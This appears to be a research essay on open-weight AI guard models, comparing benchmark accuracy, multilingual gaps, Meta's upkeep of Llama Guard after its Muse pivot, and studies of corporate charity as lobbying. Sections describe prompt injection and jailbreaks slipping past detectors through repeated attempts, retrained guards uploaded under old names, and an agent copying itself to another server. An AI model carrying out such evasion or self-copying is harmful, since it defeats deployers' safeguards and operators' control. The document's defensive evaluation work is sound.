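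- Discord gained no protection from the release of Osprey, because it already had it.

Outsiders rarely see what happens when a tool disappears, but they could when Smyte ended in 2018. Its customers had to find a replacement quickly, and Discord built one, which suggests that good substitutes were scarce. Many more exist now, so losing any one guard model would probably be less disruptive.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of which guards deployers run and what they would otherwise have used. François and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the investment firm a16z in which 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies strongly preferred open source models. But these are very large companies, and the question was about models in general. ROOST's *Releasing and consuming open source* mentions the benefit when "a startup is able to do child safety reporting for the first time". The number of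 such startups would be far more informative than the number of downloads.

### An example with 1,000 adopters

Suppose 1,000 deployers install a new free guard model. Without it, 700 of them would have used another tool and 300 would have used nothing. The developer can truthfully announce 1,000 adopters, but only 300 are newly protected.

To estimate the harm prevented, suppose each deployer's chatbot would produce 100 harmful replies a year without a filter, and the new guard stops 70 of them. Across 1,000 adopters, the guard blocks 70,000 harmful replies a year, but that total is not the effect of releasing it.

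The 300 newly protected deployers account for 21,000 of those replies. If the other 700 would each have used a tool that stops 65 replies a year, switching stops 5 more for each of them, or 3,500 in total. The release then prevents 24,500 harmful replies, about a third of the first figure. If their old tool would have stopped 75, switching lets through 3,500 more harmful replies, and the total falls to 17,500.

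Some deployers might not have launched a chatbot without a free guard. Suppose this is true of 100 of the 300. Their customers would have received no harmful replies, but now each chatbot lets through 30 a year, for a total of 3,000. The other 200 deployers still prevent 14,000 harmful replies a year, and the 700 that switched to a slightly better tool still prevent 3,500, so the net reduction is 14,500. The extra chatbots may well be worth having, but their benefit is better service, and a developer shouldn't count it as harm prevented.

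The example also depends on whether the 700 alternatives were free guard models from other developers. If they were, and one developer cancels its release, 300 deployers go without protection. If all the developers cancel theirs, up to 1,000 do. Each company's release can therefore make a modest difference even though the general practice of giving guards away makes a large one. This favours early releases over later ones that do the same job, and it gives Meta a stronger claim to credit for the first Llama Guard than for a guard released when many others are available.

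## How well do the tools protect those who install them?

The example of 1,000 adopters assumed that a guard model stops 70 of every 100 harmful replies. Measured rates vary widely, even for a single model. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of unsafe messages in one 2026 test and 89% in another.

### A comparison of 14 guard models

The lower figure comes from Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ran 14 free guards on 79,331 English samples, of which they counted 43,393 as unsafe. The samples came from four public collections and covered violence, hate speech, harassment, threats, sexual content, profanity, suicide and self-harm, and health misinformation. These are the results for the large developers' models:

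| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Unsafe samples caught | Safe samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 | 77.3% | 31% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian | 8 | 68.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 24.9% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's recall and precision (precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe). Larger models did no better than small ones, and the two largest did the worst of these six.

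Harsh and colleagues ranked the guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. But the guards that caught more unsafe samples also flagged more safe ones, so part of the gap in recall comes from how readily each guard flags content. Qwen3Guard can label a sample "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and its 84% recall counts "controversial" as unsafe. If "controversial" counts as safe, its recall drops to 46.75% and its false alarm rate to about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's. At that rate, Qwen3Guard still catches nearly twice as many unsafe samples as gpt-oss-safeguard, but its lead is much smaller than in the headline figures.

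The labels are a bigger problem. All the safe samples and almost three quarters of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. Perspective API had scored these passages for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a passage unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. More than half of the passages scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a slightly different threshold would have relabelled thousands of them. Each score is also an average for a passage's opening and its continuation, while the guards apparently judged only the opening.

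This matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard, because its verdict depends on the policy it receives. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard, notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the competitor's developers had to write one for their comparison. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate prompt for each category of harm but did not publish the wording. If their harassment prompt was narrower than Perspective's definition of toxicity, the model could have followed its instructions correctly and still been marked wrong.

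The results for each collection partly support this explanation. The model caught 20% of the unsafe web passages, but more than 80% of the samples from two small collections of plainly harmful requests. However, it caught only 36% of the unsafe samples from BeaverTails, which people had labelled, so Perspective's scores can't explain the whole result.

### Tests that agree and disagree

The 89% comes from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a test of 33 systems by researchers who do not sell guard models. They used 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every request, and the team left out borderline cases. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged none of the harmless requests. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first, catching 94.9% of the harmful requests with no false alarms. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless requests,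 while the smallest ShieldGemma caught 18.3% of the harmful ones.

Other results mostly agree that Qwen3Guard is strong and Llama Guard 4 is weak. *RealGuard* (2026) puts Llama Guard 4's recall at 63.6% for requests and 52.5% for replies. In *Exstill* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beat Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

The very low score for gpt-oss-safeguard looks like the exception. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports average F1 scores, which combine recall and precision on a scale of 0 to 100, across six benchmarks. Gpt-oss-safeguard averages 80.9, compared with 65.6 for the largest ShieldGemma. HaloGuard competes with OpenAI's guard, so its developers had no reason to inflate the OpenAI score.

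ShieldGemma's results vary even more. The version that caught 18.3% of harmful requests in BELLS-O blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. Deployers should therefore be wary of any single accuracy figure.

### A deployer with 10,000 messages a day

Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. A guard with 84% recall misses 32 of the unsafe messages, and one with 25% recall misses 150. The next table adds the false alarms among the 9,800 safe messages and compares the test that relied mostly on web text with the test that used clear-cut requests.

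| Guard model | Unsafe missed, web text | Safe flagged, web text | Unsafe missed, clear-cut | Safe flagged, clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion, then 8 billion parameters) | 32 | 4,500 | 10 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 150 | 700 | 22 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 133 | 1,100 | 59 | 200 |
| ShieldGemma, smallest version | 109 | 1,200 | 163 | 0 |

No shop could use a filter that blocked 4,500 harmless messages a day, but a pet shop would probably see far fewer false alarms, because questions about dog food rarely resemble the borderline toxic passages in the first test. The measured rates of zero are probably too low, though. With only 300 harmless requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about 127 messages a day. Waibl and colleagues also expect more false alarms on borderline messages, which they did not test.

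A deployer can best choose a guard by labeling a few hundred of its own messages and testing several guards on them. This takes much less work than training a guard, but a small company may not know to do it.

A deployer could also ask an ordinary chat model, instead of a guard model, whether each message is harmful. Waibl and colleagues tried this with a one-line instruction. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, caught 92.9% of the harmful requests with 1.7% false alarms, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model caught 93.5% with 0.3%. Both caught more harmful requests than gpt-oss-safeguard. The main advantage of specialised guards in this test was speed, since they typically answered about five times faster. These results slightly weaken the claim that free guard models benefit deployers, because a deployer who can run a small chat model already has a reasonable filter.

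### Following a policy that the deployer wrote

In these tests, the tools mostly judge whether a message is harmful in a general sense. Deployers who choose gpt-oss-safeguard usually want it to apply their own rules, which is harder.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. A harder set added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

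| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

A shop may not need to know exactly which rules a reply broke, since it can block a reply that breaks five rules even if the guard finds only four. But a guard that handles exceptions badly may block the wrong replies, and exceptions are common in real policies. The pet shop's rule against giving doses of medicine, for example, had an exception for amounts of food.

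Zhang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they asked about one rule at a time, together with the exceptions and conditions that affect it, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. But a shop with 16 rules would have to run this already slow model 16 times on each message.

### Languages other than English

Meta has published results from its internal test of Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA reproduces them. The guard caught 69% of unsafe replies in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. At these rates, if a chatbot produced 200 unsafe replies a day, the guard would miss 62 if they were in English and 114 if they were in the other languages. A less cautious cut-off might explain some of this gap, since the guard also raised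 fewer false alarms outside English. It also caught slightly fewer unsafe replies in the other languages than its predecessor did.

OpenAI published much less on this. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests in 14 languages, but only on general exam questions. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller model scored 81.9% in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI warns that these scores do not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy, but they suggest that a deployer in Nigeria should test the model carefully before relying on it.

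Translating the policy can also change the verdict. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes a project on chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers judged answers in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the project turned recurring failures into guard policies in English and Farsi. The guards sometimes gave different scores under the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. They also often approved claims that can't be checked from the text alone in any language, such as that an aid organisation existed.

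Safety tools need not be weak outside English. *Exstill* found that Qwen3Guard was the strongest of the guards it compared, both in English and in five other languages.

### Prompt injection

Other tools are supposed to protect deployers from attacks on the model itself. In 2023, Willison complained that Meta's Purple Llama barely covered prompt injection. Meta had wrongly described prompt injection as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That is a different attack, usually called jailbreaking, which the user carries out, whereas the user may be entirely innocent in a prompt injection. Willison guessed that Meta had said little because, like everyone else, it did not know how to fix the problem.

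Meta released Prompt Guard the following year and later replaced it with Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects both kinds of attack. It comes in two small sizes, and Meta's *prompt guard* page recommends the smaller one for English text on limited hardware. Waibl and colleagues found that the two sizes caught about 58% and 55% of prompt injections, with almost no false alarms. PIGuard, another detector that anyone can download, caught 92% with 0.3% false alarms. These results come from only two collections of attacks, so the detectors might rank differently on another collection.

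Missing 42% of injection attacks is more serious than missing the same share of ordinary harmful messages, because an attacker can keep trying. If someone sends five different injections and the detector has an independent 58% chance of catching each, it catches all five less than 7% of the time. Meta has addressed Willison's complaint about what its tools cover, but a deployer still should not give an agent access to customer records just because a detector is running.

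### Which harms the guards cover

Llama Guard 4 covers 14 categories, from violent crime and hate to defamation and false information about elections. Meta admits that the guard may lack the up-to-date facts it needs to judge defamation, intellectual property and elections, and recommends more complex systems where these matter. ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of content, which helps explain why it caught none of the hacking requests in BELLS-O. But it also caught only 3% of the hate speech, which is one of the four kinds it covers.

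Some guards cover the subjects that worry governments most. Llama Guard 4 has a category for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and includes hacking under non-violent crimes. Harsh and colleagues removed weapons, terrorism and cybercrime from their data, but Waibl and colleagues included 100 requests about weapons of mass destruction and 100 about cyberattacks. Llama Guard 4 caught 77% of the weapons requests and 86% of the cyberattack requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 97% and 99%, and the larger Qwen3Guard caught 100% and 99%.

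These are good results on short, blunt requests. But a trained biologist could spread a project over many innocent-looking questions, and BELLS-O does not test attacks that span several messages. Even a perfect guard would not stop misuse by people who run an open model without it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Guard models are least relevant to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Waibl and colleagues matched their categories to the first three risks and called loss of control "not applicable" to this kind of test. An AI agent could copy itself to another company's server without writing anything a guard would classify as hate, self-harm or erotica. A guard that protects a pet shop's customers well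 may therefore be almost irrelevant to a law about the most advanced models.

### OpenAI's released and internal versions

Critics would have a strong case if a developer kept an effective tool for itself and gave away a poor imitation. OpenAI has published enough about gpt-oss-safeguard for outsiders to check, at least partly, whether it did this.

The guard uses an approach that OpenAI developed for its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The company uses Safety Reasoner to block unsafe images and videos while its products are generating them, and to review text about biology and self-harm. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

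The table shows OpenAI's own accuracy figures. The last two columns are F1 scores on public collections of messages.

| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss, smaller general model | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

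In the first test, a model received several policies at once and was marked correct only if it gave the right verdict under all of them. This makes models look less accurate than they are. For example, a model that was independently right 92.5% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

The released models are somewhat worse than Safety Reasoner on that test and about equal on the public collections, and they clearly beat the general models they came from. They are therefore a reasonable approximation of Safety Reasoner, at least on text and by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI admits that they need considerable computing power and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

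A deployer who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets something close to OpenAI's classifier, though the released versions process only text. A larger difference is that OpenAI also has its own detailed, unpublished policies, fast classifiers that choose what to review, and staff who can revise a policy when it fails. The deployer has to supply these.

Other developers give outsiders less to compare. Anthropic has described the classifiers that guard its Claude models, but Waibl and colleagues left them out of their test because other companies generally can't install them.

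### What a weak result shows

Low recall counts against the claim that a guard is beneficial, because the guard can't protect anyone from messages it misses. Low recall is evidence of safety-washing only if the developer knew about the weakness and told people otherwise.

OpenAI published its figures and admissions on the day of the release. Meta's technical description of Llama Guard 4 gives the 69% and 43% recall figures and warns that attackers may be able to get past the guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says only that the guard has improved at detecting problematic messages, but it links to the technical description, so a developer who followed the link would not have been misled.

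Meta's record on the previous version, Llama Guard 3, is less clear. Meta's technical description said that it outperformed GPT-4 on an internal test that used the MLCommons categories of harm. The later figures imply that on a newer internal test, it caught 65% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 14% of safe ones. The two results show that a deployer can learn little from a company's own test. Meta may not have known of the weakness when it made the first claim, since the newer test may simply be harder.

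Engineers may read what a developer discloses in a technical description, but officials probably won't. When Meta presented Llama Guard to officials in its 2024 filing, it gave no accuracy figure.

Even a weak guard usually protects people better than none. At its detection rate on the clear-cut test, Llama Guard 4 would stop 141 of the deployer's 200 unsafe messages a day. But better free guards exist. If the deployer chose Llama Guard 4 over the larger Qwen3Guard because it already knew the Llama name, it would miss 49 more unsafe messages a day, and Meta's promotion would have made the deployer's users less safe.

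## What happens to a tool when its maker changes strategy?

A deployer who installs Llama Guard 4 relies on Meta to keep it up to date. Meta built its safety tools around the open Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, without releasing the weights. This change provides a rough natural experiment for testing why Meta made the tools. If Meta made them to promote Llama, it should have lost interest in them once Llama stopped being its main model, whereas if it meant them as a public good, it should have maintained them or handed them to someone who would.

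### From Llama to Muse

In June 2025 Meta announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported that the unit rebuilt Meta's model from scratch over nine months. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the result a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release as a pivot away from open source, though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that open Muse models would follow.

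The first came four months later, on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark for agents running on people's own computers. On 15 October Meta also published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, with some commercial limits (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). By then it was already selling access to a newer version (Meta, *Muse Spark 1.3*).

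Meta gave up Llama permanently but gave up open models for only a few months. The experiment can therefore show whether the tools existed to promote Llama, but not reliably whether they existed to promote open models in general.

### Meta's upkeep of the tools

Meta released four generations of Llama Guard between December 2023 and April 2025, about one every five and a half months. At that pace, a fifth would have come out in October 2025, but none has appeared. In August 2026, Meta's documentation still listed Llama Guard 4 as the current version.

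The releases therefore stopped before Muse Spark came out but around the time Meta began to replace Llama. Each generation of Llama Guard had corresponded to a generation of Llama, and Llama 4 had no successor. This fits the promotion claim, but it also fits a simple engineering explanation. If the team made each guard by retraining the latest Llama, it had no new model to retrain.

Meta keeps its test suites in the Purple Llama repository, a public store of code on GitHub. By mid-February 2025, 32 people had made 278 changes to it, according to Ecosyste.ms, or about 20 a month. Later that year, SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama by meta-llama* recorded a change within the previous week, although only one person had proposed a change in the previous month.

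Exceeds AI, which publishes machine-written summaries of programmers' work, shows what some contributors did next. In September 2025, after Meta had set up the new lab, one of them added tests of how well models analyse malware and reason about reports of cyberattacks. In January and February 2026, the same person was mostly keeping the project usable rather than improving it, by replacing outside software that had known security flaws.

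Contributors also made the test suite work with rivals' models. According to Exceeds AI, one added support for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and another added OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in August 2025 and was still updating the names of Gemini models the following January. The suite would hardly need this support if it existed only to sell Llama, though Meta may have wanted to compare its own models with rivals'.

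The records for the two people who worked into 2026 include no improvements to Llama Guard, and they end before Muse Spark's launch. One contributor's page still showed nothing new in June 2026, but that person may have changed jobs. The repository is public, so anyone could check whether work slowed by counting all changes in the year before and the year after April 2026.

Unanswered questions from users are a less reliable measure because some don't need an answer. In September 2024, the list kept by Ecosyste.ms included a request to Meta headed "Write sales email on watch". A real question about data for testing Prompt Guard received two comments and was closed within about three weeks. A researcher would have to remove the irrelevant requests before comparing response times.

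Meta has not taken the tools down. In September 2026 its developer site still listed its Llama protections under "Safety", but no equivalent for Muse. Other organizations also keep Llama Guard available. Nvidia was still hosting Llama Guard 4 in June 2026 (NVIDIA, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, 2025), and Mozilla.ai still supported older versions in its library in August.

### No named guard for the open Muse models

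Meta's return to open weights offers a second test, because it again had free models that deployers would need to protect.

| Open model | Released | Safety tools named in Meta's material |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, in the model's technical description |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | None, in the model's technical description |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | None, in the launch announcement |

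The descriptions of Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer both advise developers to add guardrails, and both contain the same sentence about why "system protections" matter. In the Llama 4 version, which ConductAtlas quotes, Meta then recommends its three tools for use with "Llama models or other LLMs". That recommendation is missing from the copy of Glimmer's description in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Meta does write that it tested Glimmer together with "those safeguards" to filter prompts and replies, but nothing earlier in the text identifies them. Somebody seems to have adapted the old description and removed the tools' names.

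Glimmer's users could use more protection, since 28.4% of attacks got past it in a test of attacks against agents. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 58% of attacks in Waibl and colleagues' test. If it stopped the same share of the attacks that get past Glimmer, the success rate would fall to about 12%. The real improvement might be smaller, since an attack that fools one model may be more likely to fool another.

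Llama Guard 4 is less convenient to run with Glimmer. Meta compressed Glimmer to under 20 gigabytes so that it would run on a graphics card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, which need another 24 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A pet shop with one 32-gigabyte card would have to find a compressed copy of Llama Guard 4 or use the much smaller Llama Guard 3-1B, which can't check the images that Glimmer accepts. A small guard built to run beside Glimmer would have been useful and would have made Glimmer more attractive.

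This doesn't fit well with either the public-good or the marketing explanation. A company committed to free guards as a public good would probably at least have mentioned the ones it already had. But a company that used guards to promote open models had the same reason to release one in August 2026 as in December 2023. Perhaps Meta had decided that guards were not very good promotion, or it no longer wanted the Llama name next to Muse.

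Meta has kept working on safety, but its protection has become more closely tied to its own models. It trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and resist prompt injection, and it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public. This training protects customers even if the shop never installs a filter. However, the shop can't rewrite a policy that Meta trained into the model the way it could rewrite a guard's policy, and the training doesn't protect people who use another company's chatbot.

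### Other reasons for the slowdown

Reorganisation could explain much of this, even if Meta's view of public goods did not change. The new lab had to make its own model safe. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, the model was likely to reach Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Meta then added several layers of protection for the model's use in the Meta AI chatbot. In September, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explained at length how Meta's own agent works, to help people decide how far to trust it. Engineers who did this work may have had little time for Llama Guard. Meta does not seem to have said what happened to the team that built its free tools, so it is hard to tell whether the company disbanded the team, moved it or left it as it was.

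Competition is another possible explanation. In July 2025 Roblox (2025) released the weights of its own guard model and reported that it beat Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and several others on standard benchmarks. Qwen3Guard later scored well above Llama Guard 4 in independent tests. Once better free guards exist, another Llama Guard would add little protection, and even a company that cared only about the public might spend its money elsewhere. Roblox built its guard by retraining Meta's Llama 3.1, so one of Meta's largest contributions to free guard models may have been a general model that others could turn into a guard.

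It is less plausible that Meta stopped developing Llama Guard because it was finished. In Meta's own test, the last version missed more than half of unsafe replies in languages other than English. Meta also advises developers to use English for any text that accompanies an image, but it trained Glimmer on more than 100 languages.

The competition argument justifies Meta not building a fifth Llama Guard, but it doesn't justify skipping easier steps. Meta could have released Llama Guard under Apache 2.0, as it did with Glimmer. Mozilla.ai's page still listed Llama Guard under the Llama licence in August 2026, so anyone who improved the guard and shared the result would have had to keep Llama in its name. With Llama in decline, that rule can't have been much use to Meta as advertising, so Meta seems more likely to have kept it out of neglect.

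I think this episode is moderate evidence that Llama Guard depended on Llama, but weak evidence about why Meta released it. A firm can sincerely want to help deployers while it has a product that needs a guard, then lose interest when it drops the product.

### Projects that changed hands

Some companies have given their tools to organisations that can keep developing them if the original maker changes strategy. Discord donated Osprey, its rules engine, to ROOST, which has since published the first full version. If Discord lost interest in safety software, ROOST could continue the project with Bluesky and the other platforms that use it.

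Hugging Face created Safetensors, the file format that keeps hidden code out of model files. By October 2026 the format had moved to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the project list in the site menu of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts PyTorch, software many researchers use to build and train AI models.

PyTorch itself came from Meta, which handed it over to a neutral body in 2022. Meta therefore knows how to give away an important project, and it could still benefit from PyTorch afterwards. The October post, for example, explains how developers can use PyTorch's tools to run and retrain Muse Spark Open. A transfer is better evidence of how long a project will last than of its maker's generosity.

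Guard models are harder to transfer than either of these projects. A file format can stay nearly the same for years, and a platform that uses Osprey writes its own rules, but a new owner who wants to improve a guard has to pay for fresh labelled examples and more training. ROOST could accept the weights of Llama Guard and still be unable to produce a better version, so a useful gift would also include the labelled examples and some money.

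Companies also tend to hand over tools that other organisations already want to maintain. Osprey had platforms ready to use it, and much of the industry relied on Safetensors. A foundation might reasonably turn down Llama Guard because several stronger guard models are available.

### Could OpenAI withdraw its guard?

ROOST has written that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn". This is close to correct for people who already have a copy. The Apache licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so they could keep using and sharing the model even if OpenAI deleted it from Hugging Face. This is an advantage over an online service such as Smyte, which its new owner could switch off.

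The Llama licence offers somewhat less security because it is not expressly irrevocable. Still, Meta can end it only if the user breaks the terms. In practice copies spread anyway, and in July 2026 Llama Guard 3-1B was available on Hugging Face from an account that did not belong to Meta.

A deployer who depends on such copies has to check that nobody has tampered with them. Somebody could retrain a guard to ignore one kind of fraud and upload it under the old name. Safetensors would not catch this. The pet shop can save its own copy now, along with the file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

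OpenAI can still end its support for the model by declining to make a new version, no longer answering questions and leaving the documentation to ROOST. Companies that host the model can also stop offering it, which would matter most to small deployers who can't run it themselves.

### How a guard model goes out of date

A guard's weights stay the same while the messages it reads change. Teenagers invent new slang for drugs, and attackers find wordings that get past the guard. Chatbots also gain new abilities. For example, Llama Guard 4 reads text and images, but Muse Spark 1.3 also accepts video.

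Suppose a guard model catches 80 of every 100 harmful messages at release, and each year a tenth of the messages it would have caught change into a form it misses. After three years it would catch 58. These numbers are invented, and researchers do not seem to have measured how quickly guard models decline. They could do so by testing several old versions on harmful messages collected in successive years.

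The decline should be slower for a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, because a forum can add a new word for a drug to its policy. But somebody has to notice the word first, and a better policy will not help much against an attack designed to confuse the model itself.

An outdated guard also gives no warning. When Smyte shut down, its customers knew at once they had lost their protection. But an old copy of Llama Guard will keep labelling messages "safe" in the same format and at the same speed, and the shop will learn that the guard is outdated only by checking a sample of recent conversations by hand.

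## How have researchers tested corporate good works in other industries?

Meta's change of strategy is a single case with several possible explanations. Researchers who study corporate charity and pollution have compared hundreds of companies over many years, which let them rule out more explanations. Researchers who studied free software for making AI fairer had much less data, but their subject is closer to guard models.

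### Charity and committee seats in Congress

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, asked how much American corporate charity is an attempt to influence politicians. A company can please a member of Congress by paying for a youth centre in the member's district, because the member can take some of the credit. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, who sat on the House committee that oversees finance, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. This gift alone is weak evidence of an attempt to influence Baca, because Walmart may have given the money simply to support the charity.

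The economists therefore looked for a pattern across 324 foundations of large American companies between 1998 and 2014. Tax returns list the foundations' grants, and lobbying reports list the subjects on which each company lobbies. For each company and congressional district, they counted how many of the company's main lobbying subjects fell under the committees of the district's representative. Then they checked whether the foundation gave more to charities in the district when that count rose.

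The researchers compared each company's giving to a district with its giving to the same district at other times, to separate political motives from long-standing local ties. Bank of America, for example, has many employees in New York, so it gives to charities there, and New York's members often want seats on the finance committee. The bank's giving and those committee seats would be correlated even if nobody at the bank thought about politics. But its ties to New York can't explain why its gifts would change when a member joins or leaves a committee.

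A 10% rise in the count went with a rise of about 0.4% in charitable gifts to the district. It also went with a rise of about 6.4% in donations to the member from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives money to election campaigns. To get from these figures to the political share of charity, the economists made three assumptions: all PAC money is political, non-political charity does not respond to committee seats, and a useful seat raises the value of political charity and PAC money equally. Purely political charity would then respond as strongly as PAC money does. If s is the political share of charity,

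s × 0.637 = 0.040, so s ≈ 6.3%.

About one dollar in sixteen was therefore political. Applied to all corporate charity in 2014, that share comes to $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. The sum is large because companies give much more to charity than through PACs. The average foundation gave $21,360 per district in each two-year Congress, while the average PAC gave $509.

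The 6.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 10.4%. A less strict comparison gave 15.9%, and the working-paper version, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2018), put the share at 7.1%. The estimate also depends heavily on the third assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6%.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. When a member left Congress, foundations gave less to the district, and their gifts recovered as the successor gained seniority. PAC contributions followed the same pattern. Charities with a member of Congress on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a foundation grant as similar charities without one. Well-connected charities may be better at raising money for other reasons, but foundations also became slightly more likely to give to a particular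 charity when its board member's committees became more relevant to the foundation's company.

The main gap in the data is that companies do not have to disclose gifts they make directly. Foundations accounted for only about $5.5 billion of the $17.8 billion that companies gave in 2014, so the $1.13 billion figure depends on the assumption that the other gifts were equally political. They may have been more political, since a company with something to hide would avoid using its foundation. In one strict check that followed individual charities, the link with the member's district was no longer statistically significant. Bertrand and colleagues answer that a company may switch between charities in the same district, which this check would miss.

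The test was possible because members change committees for reasons that have little to do with what local charities need. Guard models can't be tested this way, because a company releases a guard to everyone at once and can't send more of it to one politician's district. There have also been too few releases to estimate what share were politically motivated, and even a good estimate would not show the motive for any one release.

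### Donations and comments on proposed rules

When an American agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite and consider public comments. Officials expect companies to argue for their own interests, so they may give more weight to a nonprofit that seems to have nothing to gain. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies' donations affect what nonprofits tell regulators.

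They matched foundation grants to comments submitted between 2003 and 2016. Their sample included about 16,000 comments from 892 companies and about 52,000 from nonprofits that had received corporate grants. A gift counts as "recent" if it was made in the year of the comment or the year before.

| What they measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule after a recent gift | The same pair in other years | 76% more likely, or 46% in the strictest version |
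| How similar their comments are after a recent gift | The same pair's other comments | Closer by 6% of a standard deviation |
| How similar the agency's discussion of the final rule is to the company's comment, if a recent recipient also commented | Other companies' comments on the same rule | Closer by 16% of a standard deviation |

The 76% increase is from a low base. In an average year, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule, and a recent gift added 0.133 percentage points. The timing suggests that the gift mattered. In the strictest version of the analysis, gifts made in the year after a comment had no such link with commenting. If the company and nonprofit simply shared an interest in the subject, those later gifts should have been linked with commenting too.

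The researchers scored how similar two comments were by comparing the words they used, with more weight on rare words. The effect on similarity is small and not very certain, since it passes only a looser statistical test than researchers usually apply. Because two comments can use the same words to argue opposite things, the researchers also compared how negative the comments were, and found no sign that companies were funding their opponents.

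The third result matters most for policy, but it concerns the agency's explanation of the rule, not the rule itself. An agency can discuss a company's argument at length and still reject it. Companies also talk to officials in private. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency hardly changed the result, but this spending is a crude measure of private contact.

The statistics fit two explanations. Nonprofits may change their position for money, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them so that those nonprofits can afford to comment. The second is less troubling, but an official who doesn't know about the donation can still mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

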